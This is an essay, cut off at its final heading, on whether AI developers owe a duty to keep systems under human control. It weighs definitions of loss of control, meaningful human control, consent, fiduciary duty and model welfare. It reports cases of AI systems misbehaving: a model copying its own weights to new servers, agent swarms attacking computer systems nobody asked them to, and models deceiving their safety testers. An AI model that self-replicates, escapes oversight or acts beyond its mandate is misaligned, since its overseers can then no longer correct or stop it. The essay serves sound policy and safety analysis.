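# Do AI companies have a duty to keep their systems under human control, and what does it require?

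## What the claim says and what "human control" means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and software, operate other programs and work through long tasks with little human help. Many researchers, officials and company heads hold that whoever builds such a system must keep it under human control. On this view, a company that builds a powerful AI system must make sure people remain able to notice what the system is doing, correct it and stop it in time. The company owes this duty to everyone the system could seriously harm.

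People who accept that sentence as a whole often disagree about its parts. The sentence places the duty on the company, not the machine. In TU Delft's interview *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineering professor David Abbink says that responsibility belongs to people and never to an "autonomous system". The company's duty is to maintain a lasting ability to control the system, which is different from ensuring a good result. A system can give bad medical advice while fully under the company's control, and a company that has lost control may be lucky and harm nobody. The company has this duty to outsiders as well as to customers. Terms of service cannot settle the matter, because an AI system could break into the servers of a hospital that never signed a contract with the system's maker.

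### Where the claim came from

The worry is older than the industry, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The duty took something like its present form in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference that year and has since gathered 5,720 signatures. Principle 9 gives the designers and builders of advanced AI a responsibility to shape the moral implications of its use, misuse and actions. Under Principle 16, on control, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.

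Together, principles 9 and 16 only roughly match the modern claim, because principle 9 mentions builders but not control, and the principle that does mention control, 16, refers only to "humans".

Principle 16 is also hard to pin down. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said it was unclear what would count as a violation, because people made the machine and so in some sense delegated every decision it takes. He read the principle as requiring that people choose which decisions to hand over. The operator of a walking robot need not pick where each foot lands, provided they have decided to leave that to the robot. Open-ended tasks are harder. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody", because the employee already knows. Greene asked how people could delegate anything to a flexible machine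 without delegating everything, a question that fits the systems of 2026 better than those of 2017.

Company heads now say they accept the claim, so the dispute is about what it commits them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, counts losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks and asks the industry to slow down so that precautions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

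### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A bank that buys access to such a model and uses it to answer customers is a deployer.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to fix a fault in a website may read the code, change it, run the tests, publish the result and start other agents to do parts of the job, all while the person who assigned the task is away.

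A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin sat in the same place throughout training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

A misaligned system can still be under human control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that good enough safety measures may keep such a system in check. The coin agent's makers, for example, could see the error and correct it. A duty of control is thus less demanding than a duty to build a perfectly aligned system, which would be hard for companies to meet because alignment remains an open scientific problem.

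Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system before it does serious harm. For example, if an agent copies itself to rented servers abroad, the copies will keep running even if the developer shuts down all its own machines. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to a model as its own. Given the opportunity, the model copied them to new servers.

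Loss of control is active when a system evades or opposes oversight. It is passive when people, out of trust or under competitive pressure, hand over so many decisions that they can no longer check them or take them back.

Definitions of "loss of control" vary, which matters once somebody accuses a company of it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues define it much more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer the system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for a common definition and did not find one, so they proposed a scale based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage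 that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that there is no established definition in Chinese either, but it distinguishes between a machine that departs from its rules and people who have lost the ability to steer it. English speakers tend to conflate the two. The duty mainly concerns people's ability to steer. A duty that applied only at the strict end of the Apollo scale would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. The sensible threshold is the point at which correction would come too late to prevent serious harm.

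Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies. If that code helps train the next model, which then writes better training code, each generation speeds up the development of the next. In the later essay on pacing, Amodei says this is starting to happen across the industry and could, if unchecked, outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. This affects the duty to keep AI under human control because people need time to check each system, and faster development leaves them less.

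### Duty beforehand, blame afterwards

"Responsible" can refer to a duty or to blame. A pilot is responsible for checking the aircraft before take-off, which is a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. When investigators ask who was responsible for a crash, they are asking who is to blame. The claim about AI companies is forward-looking, so it already applies to a system that has never hurt anyone.

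People can be responsible for an outcome they could no longer control, as the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the accident, but people still blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. The same goes for a pilot who gets locked into an automated system that makes a collision unavoidable, if the pilot could have checked the system beforehand and did not. They conclude that designers, too, have an obligation not to make such checks impossible. An AI company that says "by then nobody could have stopped it" therefore still has to explain why it started the system without a way to stop it.

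A moral duty also differs from a legal one in that it applies whether or not any law mentions it, while a legal duty needs a source in law and usually some means of enforcement. Some rules already address loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. Uuk and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate. Duties to assess and report are narrower than a duty to keep control, so a company could comply with them and still fall short of the claimed moral duty.

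Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company might therefore have to pay for damage caused by an AI agent even if no one at the company could fairly be found guilty of a crime.

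### Three accounts of control

An invented case helps to compare what people mean by control. In March an engineer at a frontier developer sets up an agent to run every night, test the latest version of a new model and repair whatever fails. Its one-line instruction is to keep the tests passing. In April the engineer moves to another team, and the agent keeps running. In May a network technician notices traffic from the agent's machine to an address outside the company. The technician can end the agent with a single command but has no authority to interrupt work that the model's release depends on. The manager who has that authority earns a bonus for releasing on time and sees a weekly summary in which every test passes. Working out from the logs what the agent has done would take three weeks, but the release is in nine days.

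**A working off switch.** On the simplest account, this company has control because the command works. This account is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it, and without some means of halting a dangerous system, every other arrangement is ineffective. Company rules for models tend to reflect a similar idea of control. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Anthropic's published rules and a draft code from Microsoft AI both forbid models to resist shutdown. They call this the right rule for the machine, but say it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

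A person can also have a switch within reach but no time to use it. The TU Delft interview opens with Jeremy Banner, who turned on a Tesla's autopilot on a Florida road in March 2019. Ten seconds later a truck pulled out ahead, and the car went under its trailer, killing him. The manufacturer says the driver is always responsible. Abbink replies that in many such accidents nobody could realistically have intervened in time. Engineers automate what they can and leave the person at the wheel to sort out the rest, which in Abbink's view makes that person a "moral crumple zone". The network technician in the invented company could easily end up in the same position.

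**Meaningful human control.** This phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but few could define it. To define it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extended the theory to actions that people carry out through machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

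The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake failed this condition because it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a "wolf". The tracing condition requires that one can always trace what the system does to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands it. Abbink adds that this person must be aware of the moral responsibility.

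The night-time agent fails on tracking. It responds to failing tests, and the company's other reasons, such as not wanting to intrude on strangers' computers, make no difference to what it does. It also does badly on tracing. The engineer knew its purpose in March but has no idea what it is doing in May, and the technician sees its behaviour without understanding it. An investigator could still blame somebody for the decision to leave the agent running without an owner, but nobody now has the understanding that tracing requires.

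This account identifies the fault that the off-switch account misses, but it is permissive in other ways. The system may track the reasons of its designers, or even of legislators, without tracking the operator's. Those people may also have bad aims, because the conditions concern only control. Neither condition requires that the system can be stopped, so a system could meet both without having an off switch. The conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, so the account leaves open whether such a system would be under control. The account is also awkward to apply, because somebody has to decide which moral reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who share the definition may still disagree about a particular system.

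**Technical and institutional control.** Rosenbacke and colleagues instead distinguish technical control from institutional control. People have technical control if they can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. An organisation has institutional control if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that technical ability. Institutional control depends on technical control, since a manager cannot stop a system with a switch that does not work, but an organisation can have technical control without institutional control.

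In the invented company, the switch works but the institution fails on all four counts. The technician has little information and cannot interpret it. The manager who has the authority to act knows even less and is not independent, because of a bonus. They also have twelve days too few. The case is plausible. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that an agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. By their account, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

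This account makes it easier to judge a company because its questions have checkable answers: a name, a written power to halt, and a number of days. It does not settle how much information or time is enough, and it assumes that the engineering needed to stop a system is in place. It also offers little guidance on how a system should behave when nobody is thinking of stopping it, and the tracking condition is still useful for that.

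For this claim, a system is under human control when identifiable people can notice what it is doing, correct it and stop it in time. By that standard, the invented company began to lose control of its agent in April, when the engineer changed teams, although the software did not change that month.

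## Whether building a dangerous system creates a duty to control it

Keeping AI systems under human control takes staff, computing power and time, so a company that does it may release its next model later than a rival. Anyone who claims that frontier developers have a duty to maintain control therefore needs a reason that applies even to a company that would rather not. Defenders of the duty usually appeal to the danger the company creates, its knowledge and abilities, its users' trust, or its promises.

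### Exposing other people to danger

Most people accept that whoever exposes others to serious danger without their consent owes them protection. If frontier developers expose nearly everyone to serious danger without consent, they owe nearly everyone protection. The danger comes from systems that keep acting after someone starts them, so the main protection a developer can offer is to stay able to notice what the systems do and stop them. Developers could also offer compensation, but that would do little for anyone who was killed.

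The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, defends this argument with an analogy. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, the possible benefits and harms are both far larger, and the people put at risk are not asked. Häggström thinks that all of these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

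The missing figure and the failure to ask point that way. The larger stakes do so less clearly, because they include the benefits, and a model that helps millions of people is worth much more than five minutes. The example also leaves out the people with the strongest complaint, since everyone in the taxi wanted a ride. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's servers, the hospital is more like the crew of the ship under the bridge, who have never met the driver and gain nothing from the jump.

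OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show the decision was sound. Häggström compares the release with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but the three who studied the question still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead with the test.

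### Whether the danger is too speculative

A company might reply that nobody has a duty to protect others from a danger that may not exist. Häggström partly agrees. Crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war, and nobody thinks people should stay at home because of it. He also doesn't base his case on expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems unacceptable, but decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

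Häggström instead puts the burden of proof on developers, who he says should show before release that the risk is small. He thinks they have not done so. Putting the burden on them seems right, because the company decides whether the danger will exist and holds most of the evidence about it. If the public had to prove that a system was dangerous, a company could escape the duty by not investigating the danger.

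A system can also be dangerous without threatening extinction. In the September essay, Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incidents are evidence of danger even if that forecast is wrong.

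So the objection still has some force against precise claims about human extinction. Häggström puts the current risk at "double-digit percentages", but that is a personal judgement. The objection has very little force against the claim that an agent can damage a stranger's property.

### Whether anyone has consented

Consent could change what the company owes. Surgeons may cut patients who consent, and medicine requires that consent to be informed. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, explains why this rule works poorly for projects that affect whole populations. Giving every affected person a veto would make it impossible to build a railway, but an arrangement without vetoes "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson would not call that informed consent. Häggström asks instead for democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole.

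Buying an AI product does not show that a customer consents to its danger, though a company might say it does. A purchase shows that someone wants the product, given that it exists, but people cannot avoid the danger by not buying. A customer who cancels a subscription is just as exposed to a runaway agent as one who keeps it. Surveys also find concern about AI alongside widespread use. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but majorities in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's March release of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that use was rising while opinions of AI worsened.

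Elections are a better candidate. Häggström's condition is an election in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed, and in August 2025 he saw neither. The American midterms of November 2026 came closer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the data centres behind AI had become prominent in major races. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. People who rank an issue that low are mostly voting on something else. An American election also cannot represent people in Kenya or Japan, whom the same systems can reach.

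Regulators could consent on the public's behalf, as aviation authorities do when they decide an aircraft is safe enough to fly. I think this is the most promising route, and many people seem to prefer it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should decide on its development. Companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. But a regulator can consent on people's behalf only if it sees the evidence and can refuse. The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives nobody the power to refuse, because it is voluntary. Even official approval would not end the company's duty. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, and few people think certification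 ended Boeing's duty to its passengers.

Polls suggest the terms on which people might consent to AI development, although a poll result is not itself consent. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the same month, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

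These surveys cover only Americans, and they mostly concern policy rather than the moral duties of companies. Loss of control was also the lesser worry in Quinnipiac's poll, where 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Still, it is hard to read the results as permission for companies to go ahead without control.

People accept some risks without being asked. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and most pedestrians put up with it because nearly everyone gains from roads. A frontier developer could make the same argument about AI. But people tolerate drivers only if they have working brakes, a licence and insurance. Häggström concludes that it is wrong to build ever more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees of safety. The comparison with driving supports the weaker claim that a company may sometimes go ahead without everyone's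 consent, but only if it protects the people it endangers.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people will also die because of delay, and a company might conclude that it does the most good by moving as fast as it can. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats.

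Adding up gains and losses in this way ignores who bears them. Doctors may not test a promising drug on patients who have not agreed, even if the average patient would benefit. The argument also treats the reasons for building AI as if they were reasons against a duty about how to build it. A controlled system could cure diseases too, so the argument should count only what people would lose through the delay and extra expense of control.

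That loss could be large, and it might rule out a particular precaution. It would remove the duty altogether only if every useful form of control did more harm than it prevented. Amodei, who is very hopeful about the benefits, does not believe this. He calls building too fast "reckless" and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

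### Knowledge and ability

Another argument for the duty is that anyone who sees a serious danger before others do, and can reduce it without undue sacrifice, ought to reduce it. Developers see the dangers of their own models first and are best placed to reduce them.

There is good evidence that AI companies know about the danger. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Staff also use a model before the public does, because they have to run it to test it. But they do not see everything, and Häggström points out that people keep discovering new capabilities in frontier models many months after release.

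Developers can also control a model in ways that nobody else can, including a hospital that uses the model but did not build it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice.

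But knowledge and ability alone do not create so heavy a duty. A geologist on holiday who notices cracks in a dam should warn the town, but repairing the dam is the owner's job. Likewise, an outside researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model should report it, while the company that built the model has to deal with it. Ethics Unwrapped, a website at the University of Texas, compares AI developers with Ford, which sold the Pinto even though the car routinely failed rear-end collision tests. Knowing the test results made Ford's conduct worse, but Ford had to fix the car because it made and sold it.

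The argument therefore works only as a supplement to the one about imposing risk, but it does add a duty to share information. Knowing the most about a danger does not entitle a company to decide how much of it other people should face. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race that its head proposed to slow. People outside a company can judge the risk only if the company tells them what it has found.

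A sufficiently capable system might be impossible for anyone to control. Häggström argues that current safety tests are unreliable for any model that is able and inclined to deceive its testers. If a company cannot control a system, it should not build or run it. People cannot have a duty to do the impossible, but the company is still responsible for deciding to build or run the system, just as a drunk driver is responsible for deciding to drive. Amodei accepts something close to this when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

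### The trust of users

A fiduciary is someone who exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee does. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries too. Developers have discretion over how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users are vulnerable to those choices because they cannot inspect the training data or the tests. Over months of use, they also come to rely on the developer's judgement.

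Lange acknowledges that a fiduciary duty requires more than discretion over someone's interests, because employers have that discretion over employees without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. Lange finds this undertaking in the product's design. A company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user invites people to rely on it, regardless of its terms of service.

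The developer then has four duties. Loyalty means not putting its own interests, such as keeping people engaged, ahead of the user's. Care means exercising competent and informed judgement. Good faith means changing the product only for certain purposes, and candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee who puts trust money into her own business is at fault even if the investment does well.

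The duty of care is the duty most relevant to control because it requires developers to find out whether their systems are harming users. On Lange's account, a developer that could detect a pattern of harm among its users but does not look for one has already failed them. If the developer says that monitoring would be too expensive, independent reviewers should be able to check that claim.

This argument is plausible for people who use an assistant regularly, but it does not apply to strangers. The hospital has never used the product, so it has not relied on the developer, and the developer has made no commitment to it. Lange applies the argument only to users and takes no position on what developers owe society.

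AI companies often say that they work for the benefit of humanity, but even if that counts as an undertaking to everyone, they can't be loyal to everyone in the way a trustee can be loyal to one family, because people's interests conflict. Loyalty to users can also harm other people, for instance when a customer wants an agent to finish a job and does not care whose servers it breaks into. Lange allows developers to change a product to protect third parties, but the reason for protecting them has to come from another argument, such as the one from imposed risk.

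### Profit within the law

Company directors already have fiduciary duties, which on the usual view they owe to the company and its shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman used this relationship in the best-known argument that businesses have no wider social responsibilities. In a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, he argued that executives work for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible while following the law and ethical custom. He thought that executives who spend the company's money on social causes are in effect taxing the owners without having been elected. For example, he thought executives should not reduce pollution further than the law or the company's own interests required. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer should control its systems only as far as the law or its own interests require, and voters who want more control should change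 the law.

Friedman has a point about corporate charity, since a frontier developer has no obvious duty to fund schools. But avoiding harm to strangers is different from doing them a favour. Managers act for shareholders, and shareholders cannot authorise managers to do what shareholders may not do themselves. A shareholder may not endanger strangers for money, so a manager may not do it on the shareholder's behalf.

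Friedman himself objected to executives imposing costs on people who never agreed to them, and a company that endangers the public also imposes a burden without consent. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that someone who pollutes a stream in effect forces others to exchange good water for bad. He treated this as a reason for governments to act, but it also seems to be a reason for the polluter to stop, especially when the company knows more about the danger than legislators do.

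Some shareholders have also chosen to invest in public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is one, so its investors have little basis for complaining that safety work misuses their money.

### Promises

AI companies have publicly accepted responsibility for controlling their systems. If that acceptance was a promise, they ought to keep it, whatever the exact level of risk.

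Much of what company heads have said falls short of a promise. Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, with Musk saying "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. These are opinions about what should happen, not commitments to do it.

Other statements commit companies to particular steps towards control, but not to control itself. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. By November it had begun working with them. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary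 but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

Such promises still add to a duty that exists without them. A company can interpret "protect the public" in many ways, but outsiders can check whether evaluators have the access they were promised. A company that has signed a commitment will also find it harder to claim later that it never had the duty. But the duty cannot rest on promises alone, because a company could then avoid it by making none.

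Normally only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. These companies made their promises to the public, which has no practical way to release them. A company may still change some details. If embedded evaluators prove ineffective, for example, it may replace them with something that protects people at least as well, provided it announces the change and its reasons in advance.

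Simply dropping the commitment is different, particularly if others have acted on it. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it does not choose. If legislators hold back because companies made promises, a company that then abandons its promise has benefited from their restraint without doing what it said it would.

Conditional promises are easier to escape. Anthropic has said it would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether it still believes this. A stronger promise would specify which test results would make the company stop and who would judge them. As long as a company keeps running the system, it has a duty to protect people from the risk it imposes on them, even if it withdraws its promise.

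## Whether human control is the right thing to owe

A company can accept that it owes something to the people its systems endanger and still deny that it owes them control. Critics of the duty object that control is sometimes bad in itself, may wrong the systems, distracts from more pressing problems, and gives dangerous power to whoever has it.

### When control is worth wanting

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether more control over AI is better, as people who worry about losing it usually assume. The old control problem is how to avoid losing control of machines. Norbert Wiener described it in 1960, when he warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Nyholm's new control problem is to work out when complete control over a machine is clearly good and when there is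 something wrong with wanting it.

Nyholm says a person has complete control over a machine when it follows the person's values or instructions, and the person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene in what it does, and can change it or switch it off. The control must also be robust, meaning that it holds outside the laboratory as well as inside it. In practice, each of these abilities comes in degrees, and different people often have different ones. For example, a manager may be able to stop a system that only the engineers understand.

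More control can make a machine less safe. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway says "stop", the car halts in its lane and the traffic behind crashes into it.

Nyholm also thinks control can be good or bad in itself, depending on who controls what. People admire self-control, and Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth. But most people think it is wrong to control another adult, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm applies both judgements to machines. A hospital that uses an AI system is partly acting through it, so keeping the system under control is a kind of self-control. Losing control of it is a little like losing control of a car after getting drunk.

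A lifelike humanoid robot is different. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but a robot that looks and behaves like a woman represents a person. Wanting complete control over it therefore expresses one person's domination of another, which we should not want. But leaving the robot uncontrolled could be unsafe. Nyholm advises against building humanoid robots without a very strong reason.

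The industry has not taken this advice. In 2021, Elon Musk presented a humanoid Tesla robot and promised that people would be able to outrun and overpower it. Nyholm saw no need for its human shape. Lemaignan and colleagues (2026) question the usual arguments for that shape, such as the claim that a humanoid can do everything a person can. They also describe heavy public and private investment in humanoid robots.

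The best reply to Nyholm is that the duty requires only enough control to correct or stop a system in time. Nobody should want complete control over an AI agent, because an agent that waited for a person to choose every step would save no work. Limited control over other people is also often acceptable. The head of a research project may check that the team is doing the work honestly, and a teacher may stop a pupil from cheating. Neither may choose those people's friends or religion, because their authority covers only what their role requires. A developer's authority over an agent can similarly be limited to what the agent might do to other people.

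Nyholm's argument is therefore a reason to be careful about making machines look and act like people, but it does not justify giving up the ability to stop them. Most of the agents frontier developers build are software with no face or body.

### Systems that might matter morally

The objection is much harder to answer if an AI system is more than a representation of a person. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, making them safe could easily wrong them in many ways.

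Their main example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a fictional company, OpenMind, creates in the 2080s. The science of the time strongly suggests that Emma is conscious. OpenMind wants to sell her labour, but first it has to make sure that her goals are compatible with human values. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs her in the process, including these three:

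- **Deception.** OpenMind needs to know how Emma would behave if she were free, so it repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped and watches whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. Telling her the truth would ruin the test.
- **Confinement.** Emma says she would prefer to leave the research centre, and security measures prevent her. She has done nothing wrong, and imprisoning an innocent person wrongs them even if the prison is comfortable.
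- **Destruction.** OpenMind routinely deletes copies of Emma. It might call this self-defence, but many of the copies were too confused to threaten anybody, and OpenMind created the danger in the first place.

Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind could solve the problem by training Emma to consent. The training would have to start before she consented to it, and she cannot give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her. Giving her a pleasant life would not be enough either. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by saying you once supported her pay rise.

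Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would put the burden of justification on OpenMind, partly because there are so many copies of her and they run for so long. They extend the argument to near-future successors of today's models, some of which may have features that leading theories associate with consciousness.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that this must not change. He mainly criticizes Anthropic, whose published rules for its model Claude describe Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". He thinks a system trained to believe it may have rights could be impossible to control. But he would consider giving AI models rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious, according to *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving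 Rights* (Landymore, 2026).

Suleyman may be right about current models, but in a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Another 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

Some experiments also suggest a conflict between safety and welfare. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports a substantial trade-off between training models to have dispositions that would help them flourish, if they had any welfare, and training them to pose less risk to humanity. However, these experiments concern the character a developer gives a model, not whether people may monitor or pause it.

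That distinction also matters for Bradley and Saad's argument, which is about alignment rather than control. Aligning Emma means rewriting her beliefs and goals until she wants what OpenMind wants. Controlling her can interfere with her less, because a company can watch and stop a system without changing what it wants. But control still involves surveillance and confinement, so at least part of the objection applies to it too.

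Alexander and Simon (2026) offer a more complete reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system while saving its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. The law already allows governments to restrict people's liberty for public safety, as in quarantine and pre-trial detention. Alexander and Simon conclude that American law could require an off-switch even in an AI system with the legal status of a natural person, provided there were regular safety reviews. They do not think current systems qualify for that status. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) likewise finds moral consideration compatible with oversight, interruption and correction, and recommends that researchers keep their changes reversible.

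The comparison with quarantine works only if the suspension can end. A system that nobody ever restarts loses about as much as a deleted one, and Bradley and Saad ask what would stop a company from eventually destroying its backups. A company that relies on reversible shutdown should say how long it will keep the saved system and who can order a restart. An off-switch also does not address deceptive testing, which may be the hardest of the ten wrongs to avoid.

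Giving up control might not help the systems either. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems, because the systems that took power might have no concern for the others.

The duty of control still holds despite the objection, because the people Emma might harm still have a claim to protection. The objection shows that companies also have a duty not to build such systems. Once OpenMind creates Emma, it must either expose the public to a dangerous system or treat her in ways that would be wrong if she were human. OpenMind could have avoided that choice by not creating her, so it cannot use the choice as an excuse.

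Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion. They suggest a global moratorium on models more advanced than today's until there is an adequate plan for both problems. If that is unrealistic, they suggest banning designs that show signs of consciousness, or taxing companies that build them.

A duty not to build is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. A developer should at least look for signs of it before training a new kind of system, and should avoid adding them without a good reason. Developers also partly control whether a system appears conscious, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls "a design choice" in Fortune's *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about AI psychosis* (2025). There is a safety reason to look for these signs too. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will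 affect how the systems behave, whatever their moral status.

### Present harms and neglected defences

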